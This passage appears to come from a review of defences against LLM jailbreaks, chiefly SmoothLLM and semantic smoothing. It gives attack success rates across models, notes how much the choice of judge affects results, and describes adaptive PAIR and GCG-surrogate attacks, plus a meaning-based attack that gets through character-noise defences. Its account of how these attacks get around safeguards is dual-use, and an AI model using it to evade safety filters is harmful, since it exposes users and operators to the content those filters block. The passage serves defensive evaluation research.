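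How much a defence helped depended heavily on the model. Without any defence, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, so smoothing could prevent few jailbreaks. The rate was above 20% on DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B. The defences typically cut success rates by a third to a half, with the largest improvements on models that were initially weak.

Shen and colleagues also measured win rates on AlpacaEval and found that some defences reduced output quality by up to 25%. They show SmoothLLM's score only in a chart, without an exact value. They report that "SmoothLLM" used up to five times as many tokens as an undefended model, but the reference they give is to the semantic version. Three copies with character noise should use about three times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues measured a similar increase in time, from 42 to 128 seconds per MT-Bench prompt.

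The benchmark also shows how much the choice of judge affects attack results. Shen and colleagues compared a keyword judge with three language models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.07 and 0.13, and the keyword judge consistently reported higher attack success rates.

Xu and colleagues checked their judges against human labels for 1,068 responses. A list of refusal phrases matched the human labels 78% of the time, GPT-4 87%, and a small classifier they trained for the task 92%. The phrase list's 22% error rate is larger than many of the differences between defences, so attack success rates from groups that use different judges are hard to compare, even when the wrappers are the same.

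### Newer models

*Breaking the Assumptions* has the most recent results for SmoothLLM. The audit, from August 2026, used 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources, and the people who wrote them had not designed them to beat this defence. With ten copies and swap noise at q = 10%, the success rates were:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
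| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four of the six models refused every attack without a defence, so adding one could not improve their results. On Granite, SmoothLLM stopped a few attacks, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The increase on Phi-4 is harder to dismiss. The audit estimates that a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but it made 30 comparisons between defended and undefended models and did not correct for multiple comparisons. It suggests that the increase occurs because noise leaves the request readable but weakens the model's learned tendency to refuse it.

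The majority vote could also have contributed. If the model complies with a prompt 75% of the time, most of the ten copies will be jailbroken 92% of the time. But voting could raise an expected 24 successes to about 30 at most, so the rest of the increase must come from the noise or from chance.

The corrected tilted rule would avoid this danger because it answers the original prompt and is therefore at least as safe as the undefended model.

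These results do not show how much accuracy current models lose, because the audit did not test harmless prompts. The result for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, covers only attacks. Separate experiments with typing errors suggest that strong models handle damaged text better, but those experiments did not use SmoothLLM's wrapper.

Code and long documents are also largely untested. MT-Bench includes some programming questions, but Wang and colleagues report only the average over all topics. None of the independent comparisons tests how smoothing affects whether a program runs or whether a model finds the right detail in a long contract.

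Single-prompt tests may also overstate how safe the newer models are. In another part of the audit, attackers spread a harmful request over four turns of conversation, and DeepSeek-R1's failure rate was 75.7%. That experiment used a conversation monitor rather than SmoothLLM, so it is unclear whether smoothing would have helped.

No group outside the original team appears to have tested the tilted vote by name. The nearest equivalent is the two-copy wrapper that Mai and colleagues used, though they did not present it as a tilted vote. No one seems to have published evidence from a product that uses SmoothLLM or the tilted vote with real customers either. The audit ran its models on a single workstation and, like the other comparisons, used research benchmarks. False refusal rates on everyday traffic and the share of real prompts that are attacks remain unknown.

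### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these tests used attacks built against an undefended model. A real attacker may know about the wrapper or be able to observe its responses, so an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, is a more demanding test.

The SmoothLLM team tested adaptive attacks in an experiment reported in Robey's thesis. GCG normally relies on gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output, but random character changes prevent it from calculating these for the full wrapper. GCG therefore targeted a surrogate, a simplified stand-in for the defended model. With ten copies and the ordinary majority vote, the adaptive attacks were no stronger than ordinary GCG attacks.

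This is limited evidence of robustness. The attack may have failed because the surrogate was a poor substitute for the wrapper. GCG is also the kind of attack that character noise handles best. The guarantee by Kumarappan and Mehrotra doesn't cover adaptive attackers, though they accept that surrogate attacks are possible in theory.

The independent results are much worse for the defence. Wang and colleagues ran PAIR on 50 harmful requests, first against the undefended model and then against the model with the defence in place. The success rates were:

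| Model and defence | No defence | Attack built without the defence | Attack built against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM | 64% | 30% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, backtranslation | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| Llama-2, SmoothLLM | 36% | 2% | 18% |
| Llama-2, backtranslation | 36% | 2% | 6% |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 92% | 24% | 98% |
| Vicuna, backtranslation | 92% | 6% | 44% |

SmoothLLM no longer protected Vicuna or GPT-3.5, where attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defence, by three or four requests out of 50. On Llama-2 it still halved the attack success rate. This version used only three copies of each prompt, so one with ten might have done better.

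Some of the increase may be due to chance. PAIR makes up to 60 attempts per request in this set-up, and SmoothLLM draws new noise for each, so a weak prompt may occasionally get past the defence. That would still matter if users can try as often as they like.

PAIR gained far less when its inventors tested SemanticSmooth this way and when Lin and colleagues tested DR-Smoothing. These experiments used different prompts and settings, so they don't establish a ranking.

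An attack can also get past SmoothLLM without having been designed to do so. *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) presents an attack that works through meaning and compares it with PAIR and AutoDAN:

| Attack | No defence | Swap noise | Insert noise | Patch noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 76% | 48% | 62% | 52% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 56% | 78% | 74% |
| Semantic representation attack | 92% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

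The paper explains the last row much as the audit explains Phi-4's result, by suggesting that altered prompts may be unlike those on which the model learned to refuse. The increase from 92% to 100% is weak evidence for this. All twelve percentages are even, which suggests only 50 prompts per cell, and a difference of four prompts could be due to chance. There is much clearer evidence that the defence failed to stop the attack.

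A tilted vote might stop some attacks that get past a majority vote, but it would help little against prompts like these. If every prompt had the same chance of succeeding on each copy, that chance would have to be about 92% for prompts to succeed on at least two of three copies 98% of the time, the success rate against SmoothLLM on Vicuna. All ten copies would then succeed about 42% of the time. If that chance varied between prompts, the tilted vote would let through more than 42%.

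The estimate assumes that the 98% reflects reliable prompts rather than lucky attempts. If some were lucky, the tilt is more effective than the estimate suggests. But the estimate also assumes that the attacker makes no further changes. PAIR found those prompts by testing against a majority vote, and an attacker facing a tilted vote could search for prompts that survive more consistently. Answering the original prompt would not stop such an attack either, because a fluent jailbreak that survives heavy character noise will usually work without the noise.
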